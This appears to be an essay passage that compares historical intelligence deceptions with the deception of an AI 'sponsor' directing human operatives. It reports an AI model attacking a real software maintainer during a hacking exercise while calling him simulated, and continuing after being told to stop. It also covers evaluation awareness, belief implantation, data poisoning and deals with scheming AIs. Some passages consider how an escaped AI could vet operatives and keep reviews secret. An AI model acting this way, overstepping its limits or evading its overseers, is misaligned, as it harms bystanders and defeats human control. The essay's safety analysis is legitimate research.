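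The British never controlled everyone who reported on Britain. OSTRO, who worked from Spain or Portugal, sent the Germans reports from an invented network in England. The British feared that he might guess the invasion site by chance, and their schemes to get rid of him failed. When OSTRO started inventing bomb damage, the British plotted his false locations on a map and adjusted their own double agents' reports until the average of all the reported locations was where they wanted it. So a source that the opponent cannot influence may still be of little use to its sponsor if the opponent knows what it reports and can offset it.

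### Two staged deaths

On 29 May 2018, Ukrainian police reported that a gunman had killed Arkady Babchenko, a Russian journalist and Kremlin critic living in Kyiv. Less than 24 hours later, he appeared at a press conference. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had staged the murder to stop a real one.

The BBC's *The inside story of the faked murder that fooled the world* describes how Babchenko's murder was faked. In early April a weapons manufacturer, Borys Herman, asked a former priest named Oleksiy Tsymbaliuk to kill several people. Tsymbaliuk went to the SBU and then secretly filmed Herman handing over the first payment. On the day of the supposed murder, a make-up artist applied pig's blood to Babchenko. His wife called the police, and paramedics pretended to treat him in case anyone was watching. An ambulance took him to the mortuary, and a photograph of him lying in blood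 appeared on social media. Tsymbaliuk texted Herman that the job was done and told him to check the news.

The obvious way to check Tsymbaliuk's word was to follow the news, and the SBU had arranged that too. Many of the people who repeated the story were sincere. Babchenko's friend and employer wept at the apartment and then told reporters that Russia was responsible. The Committee to Protect Journalists condemned the killing, according to CPJ's *The many questions about Arkady Babchenko’s staged murder in Ukraine* (2018). A sponsor that counted each article and tribute as separate evidence would have become almost certain that Babchenko was dead, although nearly all of them were based on the same staged scene.

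The hoax deceived friends, journalists and press-freedom groups, and speakers raised the reported death at the UN Security Council within hours. It is less clear whether anyone in Russia believed it. The SBU says that Vyacheslav Pivovarnik, a man in Russia, discussed the final payment with Herman the next morning and sent him a list of 47 targets once he believed Babchenko was dead. One journalist on the list thinks the SBU added 17 of the names, including hers.

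Herman at first said that he too had been working for Ukrainian intelligence, and had chosen a priest because a priest would not kill. The SBU's head later announced that Herman had pleaded guilty and received four and a half years in prison, according to *Ukraine Jails Man Accused Of Plotting Babchenko Murder*. Burdyga and Goncharenko (2018), in *Russian journalist's faked murder remains a mystery*, add that the court heard the case behind closed doors. Pivovarnik denied the accusations, said he worked for the SBU himself and called the affair an SBU plot. Herman's conviction supports the claim that he arranged a killing, but the claim that someone in Russia believed the killing had happened is based on messages the SBU supplied.

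Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, says it did something similar at the end of 2025. On 27 December the Russian Volunteer Corps, a militia of Russians fighting for Ukraine, announced that a Russian drone had killed its commander, Denis Kapustin. On 1 January 2026 the HUR said he was alive. Meduza's *‘White Rex’ lives* (2026) reports the agency's claim that Russian security services had ordered his assassination for $500,000 and that Ukrainians had collected the money. The next day the HUR released drone footage that appeared to show a direct hit on Kapustin. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's military intelligence faked the death of Denis Kapustin* reports that the agency had used this footage to collect the bounty.

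Some Russians believed the story, since RFE/RL describes war bloggers celebrating the death. But RFE/RL calls the $500,000 a public reward for information leading to Kapustin's capture, which differs from a fee for killing him. The HUR said it had edited the footage and shown it to officials it did not name. The claim that those officials were fooled and paid comes from the HUR itself, which has good reason to boast about taking its enemy's money.

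Staged deaths are very rare, so an ordinary reader is right to believe a report of a murder. Whoever ordered the murder has more reason for doubt, because authorities stage deaths when they discover murder plots. Suppose authorities discover 20 of 100 plots, stop 15 openly and stage a death in the other five. If half of the 80 plots they miss succeed, the plotters will read about 45 deaths, of which five, or 11%, were staged. A sponsor that estimated this rate from news reports in general would put it far too low.

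### Pages written for machines

Authorities could also influence what an AI reads without controlling any of its operatives. If they put false pages on the web, the AI's search tool may find them within hours. Developers may also collect the pages and train a later model on them, but this takes months and depends on whether the pages stay up long enough and which ones the developers keep.

The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten chatbots tested on 15 false claims spread by the network repeated them in about a third of their answers. Few people read the sites, so some people think they exist mainly to influence language models, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

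*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a much smaller effect. Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, sometimes to dispute it. The difference may be partly because NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests to write up the false claims as articles. The paper concluded that the chatbots mostly used the network on subjects where reliable sources had published little ("data voids"). On this view, the chatbots used the sites because few other pages were available, not because the sites had changed the models more generally.

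That would reassure someone asking a chatbot about a well-known war, but it should worry a covert sponsor. The sponsor would want to know whether a warehouse had burned down the previous night or the police had arrested a particular driver. Hardly anyone publishes on such questions, so a search might find only a police notice and a short article in a local paper.

### Beliefs implanted in training

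A developer can try to change a model's beliefs directly. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had a language model write many documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained the target model further on them as if they were ordinary web text. This worked for all but the most implausible claims. The researchers suggested using this method to protect the public, for example by giving a model false information about dangerous subjects, or by making a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) believe something that would lead it to reveal itself.

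A model might repeat an implanted claim without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model used the claim in problems only indirectly related to it, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged or told to examine its own beliefs, and whether the claim resembled genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. Neither stating the claim in a prompt nor directly editing the model's internal workings produced a belief that passed these tests. Training on synthetic documents often did, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

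An opponent would rarely need to contradict basic knowledge. It could mislead a sponsor just by implanting a belief that a certain bank never reports large transfers, or that a certain courier firm is safe. Such claims conflict with almost nothing else the model has learned. None of these experiments involved deceiving an AI that was directing people, so this is an inference from the kinds of claim that proved most durable.

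Outsiders would find this much harder than developers, because they would have to get documents into the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. But the flaw did no more than make the models produce gibberish when their input contained a particular phrase. Planting a false belief that holds up under questioning is more ambitious and might take many more documents.

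### Trying the story on a copy

Anyone with a copy of the sponsor's model could also rehearse a deception on it. They could show the copy a staged event, ask what looked wrong, and try again with a copy that remembered nothing of the earlier attempts. Each rehearsal would take little effort. The SBU could not do this with the person it wanted to fool when it staged Babchenko's murder. This is only an argument. The nearest experimental evidence is the test by Pfründer and colleagues, in which Llama could usually rewrite an invented story until a classifier accepted it.

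If the sponsor would believe only one in ten of the stories its opponent drafts, an opponent that picks a draft at random succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose the opponent instead tests the drafts on a copy and sends one that the copy believes. If the copy's verdict matches the sponsor's 90% of the time, both for drafts the sponsor would believe and for drafts it wouldn't, the chance of success rises to 50%. Out of every 100 drafts, the copy would believe 18, and the sponsor would believe nine of those.

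The copy would be a worse guide if it lacked the sponsor's notes. After months of work, the sponsor might know that the driver in the story had retired, or might have fallen for the same trick before. If the copy's verdict matched the sponsor's only 60% of the time, the rehearsal would raise the chance of success from 10% to 14%. The opponent would therefore gain most from having both the model and the notes. A developer would have both for a system on its own computers. If the system had escaped, the developer would still have the original model but not the notes written since. If the developer had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone could rehearse on it.

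Human handlers are less exposed to this. An opponent can study a handler's habits for years, as the KGB apparently did with the CIA's beliefs about false volunteers, but the handler can remember each attempt at deception.

### When the humans mean what they say

An AI that people can mislead so easily also has trouble recognising an honest offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to take over. Developers might offer it something it wants, such as money for a cause it cares about. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws or demonstrate that it is misaligned. The main obstacle, according to the article, is making the offer credible, because the AI may doubt that the developers will keep their promise.

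A larger reward can make up for some doubt about whether it will be delivered. Suppose that continuing in secret is worth 1 unit to the AI. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the humans will keep their word, an offer of 3 units is worth 1.5 units to it, and it should accept. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, they have to offer more than 10 units. But as Redwood Research points out, an implausibly large offer may be less credible. If an offer of 12 units reduces the AI's estimate to 5%, the offer is worth only 0.6 units and the deal fails, even though the humans would have kept their word.

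Redwood Research suggests having a separate foundation hold the money, with trustees who represent the AI, so that the AI would rely more on them than on the company. Developers could also build a record of kept promises by paying immediately for help they can verify immediately. Both ideas would help an AI that could check for itself that the foundation existed and the money had been transferred, but an AI inside the company might know about them only from text the company had given it.

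The article also proposes training the AI on documents about the deal, so that it knows about the deal in later conversations. This is very close to the method Wang and colleagues used to implant falsehoods. An AI that remembered a generous deal could not easily tell whether the deal was real or its developers had only written documents about one.

For this reason, Redwood Research lists teaching AIs synthetic facts among the practices that could damage human credibility. According to the article, the technique may be only partly effective, so developers who use it may still need to bargain with the AI. It might discourage an early AI from attempting a takeover, yet fail to get useful safety work out of it or convince anyone that later systems are dangerous. The developers would then have made a deal harder to reach and gained too little in return.

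It also suggests that a company could promise never to lie to its models when a prompt contains a special marker that only the company can produce. The marker would prove who was speaking, but the model would still need a reason to think the company kept its promise. The model would also risk more than the humans by negotiating, because they could keep whatever it revealed, while it would normally forget the conversation.

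An AI sponsor outside its developers' control would face the same choice if the authorities offered it terms. They could trap it with a false offer if it believed every one, but if it believed none, it would also turn down the offers they meant to honour.

### What a large deception costs

Deceiving a sponsor through many channels at once takes a lot of people. Masterman says a single captured parachutist might need a handler, a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car and a housekeeper. In 1943 British planners wanted to invent seven to ten army divisions but had too few people to send the radio messages that real divisions would have sent. The work did not properly begin until the following winter. Today, language models would greatly reduce the labour needed to produce the false messages, but people would still have to build physical decoys such as dummy landing craft.

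A deception is also more likely to leak when many people know about it. Masterman describes German internees on the Isle of Man who exchanged secret signals with a camp that held JEFF, one of the double agents. Some of the internees then went home, and British investigators thought it almost certain that JEFF's story had reached Germany with them. The Germans apparently took little notice. People who don't know about the deception can expose it by accident. When the double agents were sending false reports about flying bombs, London's evening papers printed maps of where the bombs had really fallen.

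Deception by authorities can also harm the public. After Babchenko reappeared, a spokesperson for Russia's foreign ministry said that nobody would trust the Ukrainian government in such cases again. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but a government that fakes a murder does give people a reason to doubt its next announcement. Officials may hesitate to deceive because of such harms. The British Cabinet at first rejected the plan to mislead the Germans about flying bombs because ministers did not want to be responsible for which areas the bombs hit.

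Authorities could avoid misleading the public by showing a false page only to the sponsor. They would then have to know which requests came from the sponsor, and the sponsor might notice if it looked at the same page from another country and found different text. A developer doesn't have this problem with a system on its own computers, because the developer can supply the instructions, the search results and even the date. An escaped system could choose its own sources. It would keep any false beliefs it had learned in training, but its former developers could not implant new ones unless it trained itself on text they had planted.

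The authorities also would not know everything an escaped system could check. For much of the war, the British assumed that Germany had other operatives in Britain whom they had not found. They had some reason to, since the Germans had told one recruit, codenamed HITTITE, to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until somebody approached him. Masterman concluded that the undiscovered operatives did not exist, and that fear of them had led the British to miss opportunities to deceive the Germans. People trying to deceive an AI might hold back in the same way if they could not tell which cameras, archives or paid observers it was using.

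## Whether more suspicion or a second reviewer would help

An AI sponsor that knew about these dangers could trust all its operatives less, or have someone else check its judgements. The CIA has tried both. Its suspicion led it to imprison a genuine defector, and it introduced a formal system for checking its sources only after the Soviet, East German and Cuban services had deceived it for years.

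### Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko worked for the part of the KGB that watched foreigners inside the Soviet Union. He first offered information to the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected early in 1964, soon after President Kennedy's assassination. The assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, had lived in the Soviet Union. Nosenko said that he had seen the KGB's file on Oswald and that the KGB had never used him. The Soviet government would have wanted the US government to believe this whether or not it was true.

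An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned the CIA that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and Nosenko seemed to be one of them. Nosenko had also claimed a higher rank than he had held and invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow so that the CIA would take him in quickly. The agency kept him in solitary confinement for more than three years, but he never confessed to being a plant. In 1968 a new review concluded that he was genuine, although one of his first CIA handlers disputed this for decades.

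The suspicion was based on a theory held by James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence. In Orleans's summary, Angleton believed that the KGB was almost all-powerful, that Soviet volunteers and defectors were probably all false, and that the KGB had a source high up in the CIA. Heuer (1987), in *Nosenko*, calls the supposed scheme the "master plot".

Heuer distinguishes five ways people judged Nosenko. Some asked whether the KGB had a motive to send him. Some looked for contradictions in his story, and others compared it with that of a source they already trusted, such as Golitsyn. A fourth group added up what the KGB would have lost by letting him talk. A fifth worked out what else should happen if he was false, and checked whether it did. People who used different approaches could argue for years without answering each other. Nosenko's supporters pointed to the espionage cases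 that the FBI had opened because of his information, which they thought the KGB would never have given up willingly. Believers in the master plot took the value of that information only as evidence of how large the coming deception must be.

The theory could also survive new witnesses, because its believers could suspect anyone who supported Nosenko of being part of the plot. Even Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States for many years, came under suspicion. The Soviet Union executed him in 1988.

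Angleton's side had reason to discount accurate reports, which are weak evidence when a service willing to give away true information may have supplied them. But it erred by counting only the evidence against Nosenko. Suppose a genuine defector makes a suspicious slip in 20% of his answers and a false one in 40%. Each slip doubles the odds that he is false. Each clean answer should multiply those odds by 0.75, because a genuine defector gives one 80% of the time and a false one only 60%. A genuine defector who answers ten questions will typically make two slips. If his questioners begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that he is false, counting all ten answers lowers this to about 29% (2² × 0.75⁸ gives odds of 0.4 to 1), while counting only the slips raises it to 80%. Questioners who count only slips will judge nearly anyone false if they ask enough questions.

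They may also have misjudged the evidence they did count. A CIA memorandum of March 1964 described Nosenko's useful intelligence as "practically nil". A later reviewer at the agency found that this was wrong and that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service who had the experience to judge it.

Adding up the opponent's losses gives the right answer about Nosenko, but it helped mislead the CIA about Zhomov. Many officers trusted him because they thought the KGB would never risk a staff officer as a false volunteer. Trusting officers, too, can explain away contrary evidence. While Zhomov was telling the CIA how brilliant Soviet surveillance had become, the KGB made a blunder that exposed two of its other false volunteers. Orleans says that the Moscow station seems to have attributed the blunder to the KGB's habitual clumsiness, although that contradicted Zhomov's reports.

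The damage done by Angleton's theory is hard to measure. Paul Redmond, who later ran counterintelligence at the CIA, says that it paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc, and that the reaction against it in the mid-1970s was so strong that spies inside the agency went undetected and opponents controlled many of its cases. The CIA's own study is less definite, because its author had too little time to examine the effect on other operations in depth and the people consulted disagreed. But in 1971 Burton Gerber reviewed sources whom Angleton had condemned as false and found that most had probably been genuine. The agency went from rejecting genuine sources to trusting false ones, without getting much better at telling them apart.

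An AI sponsor could make the same mistake much faster, because a theory written into its instructions would affect its judgement of every operative at once. It could protect itself by writing down, before each check, which result would count in the operative's favour, since a check with no such result would be pointless.

### Models that suspect a test

Some AI models are already suspicious, though mainly of the people testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

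The model was in an evaluation, so its suspicion was correct. But a model that suspected a test every time would also score 100% on this measure. Calibration depends on how often the model suspects a test when nobody is testing it. Suppose one in ten of a model's tasks is a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 30% of real tasks. Only about 26% of its suspicions would then be right. A careful model might also reasonably consider the possibility of a test every time without believing it.

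A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. In Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, cited by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an AI judge scored each audit transcript using readings of the model's internal activity. It found that in 43% of transcripts Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that the report gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

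An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when a model wrongly decides that something is fake. UK AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked the maintainer of a piece of public software while describing that person as a character invented for the exercise.

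*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such assistants would have the same file, so it was almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which was also the conclusion that allowed Mythos 5 to continue its task.

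The researchers then replayed the case in a simulation and added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work showing that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

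Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, and think the most likely motive was to complete the task. Their evidence comes only from hacking exercises, and they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Still, a sponsor with the same habit would doubt the wrong things. It might accept an operative's report that a job was done, but then dismiss a message about an injured bystander as part of a test.

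It is also unclear whether suspicion of tests would help a model to judge people. Signs that a situation is artificial, such as tool results that look invented, have little to do with signs that an operative is false. The people, streets and most of the events in a doubled operative's reports are usually real. GPT-6 Astra said that tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs of a simulation where they were, but we cannot infer from this whether it would have noticed that the KGB had dictated Zhomov's reports.

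Credulity is also harder to measure when a sponsor suspects it is being tested. If it checks its operatives' reports carefully only when it suspects an evaluation, its developers may deploy it without finding out that it is otherwise careless. Järviniemi and colleagues had this difficulty with newer Claude models, which attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but also recognised much more often that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

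### How services check a source

Checking a source is more useful than general suspicion, because the result of a good check can count for or against the source. Begoum recommended the polygraph, surveillance and background checks. Orleans also lists comparing the source's reports with those of others, setting tasks that test the source, and recruiting someone inside the opposing service who might know the truth. An AI sponsor could compare reports well but would need people for most of the other checks.

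All these methods were difficult to use with Zhomov because he worked in Moscow, where the KGB controlled the surroundings. The CIA learned most from someone outside the operation, Sergey Papushin, a former officer in the same part of the KGB as Zhomov, who defected to the FBI in New Jersey in November 1989. Papushin recognised Zhomov in a photograph. Zhomov had told the CIA that his failing marriage was one reason he wanted to leave for America, but Papushin said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. Papushin gave no sign of knowing that Zhomov was a double agent, so he had no obvious reason to slant his account.

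The plan to get Zhomov out of the country was partly a test. A genuine volunteer who wanted to live in America would have a strong reason to go, while the KGB would be reluctant to let a serving officer leave. Zhomov failed the test, but that did not quite settle whether he was genuine. A man on the Leningrad train, possibly Zhomov, passed the station chief's wife an angry note saying that the false identity was too risky to use, which a frightened but genuine spy might also have written. The CIA concluded that Zhomov was not genuine only when he then appeared openly with the surveillance team. By that time the KGB had learned one of the agency's escape routes from the test.

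Handlers often resist such checks. Redmond describes officers who refused to believe that their own sources could be fabricators or doubles, "particularly when promotions were involved". Reviewers can also have careers to protect. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position in the Nosenko dispute would stop him from advancing in the CIA's operations branch, and he considered leaving for a doctorate. An AI sponsor could order a review of its favourite operative with no promotion or career of its own at stake.

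In 1987 the CIA began developing a formal procedure, the Agent Validation System, so that checks would not depend on a handler's willingness. Its operations directorate introduced the system in 1991. Begoum and Orleans both say that a service should keep re-examining its sources. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) proposes that agencies also regularly recheck AI systems that help analyse intelligence, as they do officers with security clearances, instead of approving them once.

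A reviewer can also be working for the opponent. Ames was a counterintelligence officer in the CIA division that ran Zhomov, and the first names he sold to the KGB belonged to false volunteers whom the agency had already identified. The KGB could work out from this which tricks had failed, and Ames later advised it on how to improve its tricks. Graves gives the example of Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while heading the MI6 section responsible for catching Soviet spies. An AI sponsor's second reviewer would be another system that an opponent could corrupt, and corrupting it would reveal exactly which deceptions the sponsor had noticed.

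### A manager made from the same model

The easiest reviewer for an AI sponsor to arrange would be another copy of itself. Anthropic tried something like this in its office shop, where it gave Claudius, the overgenerous AI running the shop, an AI manager.

Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80% and that Claudius gave away half as many items. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop more per item than a discount would have. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the high approval rate does not prove bad judgement. But Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of its manager. It noted that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect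 of two copies of the same model.

One proposed contract shows such a blind spot more clearly. An employee asked the shop to agree on a price for January's onions, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out differently. Claudius saw no problem, and the manager called the idea brilliant. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, an American law of 1958 that bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the deal at once. Catching the problem required somebody who knew about the law or thought to look for one, and a third copy of the model would probably have liked the contract too.

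The value of a second reviewer depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a sponsor believes 30 of every 100 false reports, and acts on a report only if a reviewer believes it too. If the reviewer also believes 30% of false reports, but its errors are unrelated to the sponsor's, about nine of the 100 will get past both. If the reviewer is a copy of the sponsor and believes 90% of the false reports that fooled the sponsor, 27 will get past both.

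The copy also does less harm to honest operatives than an independent reviewer does. If the sponsor and the reviewer each reject 10 out of every 100 true reports, an independent reviewer raises the number lost from 10 to 19. A copy that rejects nine of the same ten, plus one other, raises it only to 11. Adding a copy therefore changes little, though the sponsor may feel more certain because two reviewers agreed.

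Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help less than a sponsor would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models choosing wrong ones at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. A sponsor would most want these larger, more accurate models as reviewers. The study did not test whether the same liars would deceive different models, and the overlap could be larger or smaller in that case.

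Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) examined why groups of AI agents sometimes behave less safely than a single agent. In software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore the problems they found or pass them on.

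This can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If a sponsor working alone checks 80% of its operatives' reports, 20% go unchecked. If it gets a partner and each checks a random half, 25% go unchecked. In Srinivasan's experiments, neither group chats nor having the agents criticize each other's work reliably helped. Putting one agent in charge of safety did help, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone. The pairs of equal models that escalated a failing investment 99.2% of the time had neither arrangement.

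### What a useful review would need

However, a sponsor could follow fixed procedures instead of relying on a second opinion from a similar mind, and the shop provides some evidence that such procedures work. In its first months, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits became longer, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. The checks worked because they brought in facts from outside the conversation, whereas the manager mostly added another judgement of the same facts.

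But Claudius's suppliers were not trying to defeat the procedure. An opponent who learns that a sponsor always asks for a receipt will supply receipts, just as Ames's information helped the KGB prepare volunteers who would pass the CIA's checks. A sponsor would have to vary some of its checks and keep them secret, though it could still apply the basic ones without exception. If SOE had been unable to accept any message without the agreed error, Blizard could not have explained away the missing errors.

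The experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that even a copy of the same model could be of some use as a second reviewer. The model judged the situation better when researchers asked it a direct question than when it was pursuing its task. The longer it had worked on the task, the more likely it was to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A sponsor could therefore show an operative's file to a fresh copy with no task to finish and ask only whether the operative was genuine. The copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge, but would be less likely to be biased toward a particular answer. It would also need the power to stop the operation, since Mythos 5 continued attacking in situations where it condemned the attack when asked.

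A second reviewer would do better to read the operative's original messages and form its own view before reading the sponsor's summary. Järviniemi and colleagues mention an earlier incident involving Mythos 5 in which, by Anthropic's account, one of the company's monitoring systems would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A reviewer who starts from the sponsor's summary can be misled by its excuses in the same way.

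A human reviewer would differ more from the sponsor than another model would, but could read far less. If people were responsible for the sponsor, they could also examine the system itself. Graves points out that people can pause an AI, copy it and partly translate its internal activity into words, which no service could do with Ames or Philby. Such a translation might show that a sponsor had noticed a contradiction in an operative's story and left it out of its report, but it could not reveal a contradiction the sponsor had missed.

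Giving the reviewer a separate job may help. Anthropic added a third AI to the shop to design and order printed clothing, and thinks it did better than the manager partly because its role was clearly different from Claudius's. If a reviewer's only job were to look for false operatives, it would at least be clear who was responsible for finding them. But its developers should not reward it simply for each operative it condemned, since that would give it an incentive to inflate its count, like a handler paid by the recruit. It might then treat honest operatives as false, as the CIA did with Nosenko.

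### Reviewing a secret operation

Every outsider who sees a file might reveal it. If each outside review has a 2% chance of exposing a covert sponsor's operation, the chance that at least one of 50 reviews exposes it is about 64%. Human intelligence services accept weaker reviews for the same reason. Only five people at CIA headquarters knew about Zhomov, so most of the agency's KGB experts could not have pointed out what was wrong with his reports.

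An AI sponsor that controlled its own computers would have one advantage over the CIA, because it could use several models from different developers as reviewers without telling anyone outside. None of them would have a career to protect or a friend to confide in, and it could delete their working notes afterwards. But these reviewers would also be the most likely to make errors like its own, and they would have only the file to go on. If the opponent had written most of that file, they could all reason well and still agree on the wrong answer.

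Outsiders might know something new, but they are harder to consult in secret. The employee who knew about the onion law needed to see only the terms of one contract, and a sponsor could ask a lawyer or an engineer a similarly narrow question. That would work when a single fact is enough, but it would not have exposed the German deception in the Netherlands, because somebody had to see several pieces of evidence together to detect it.
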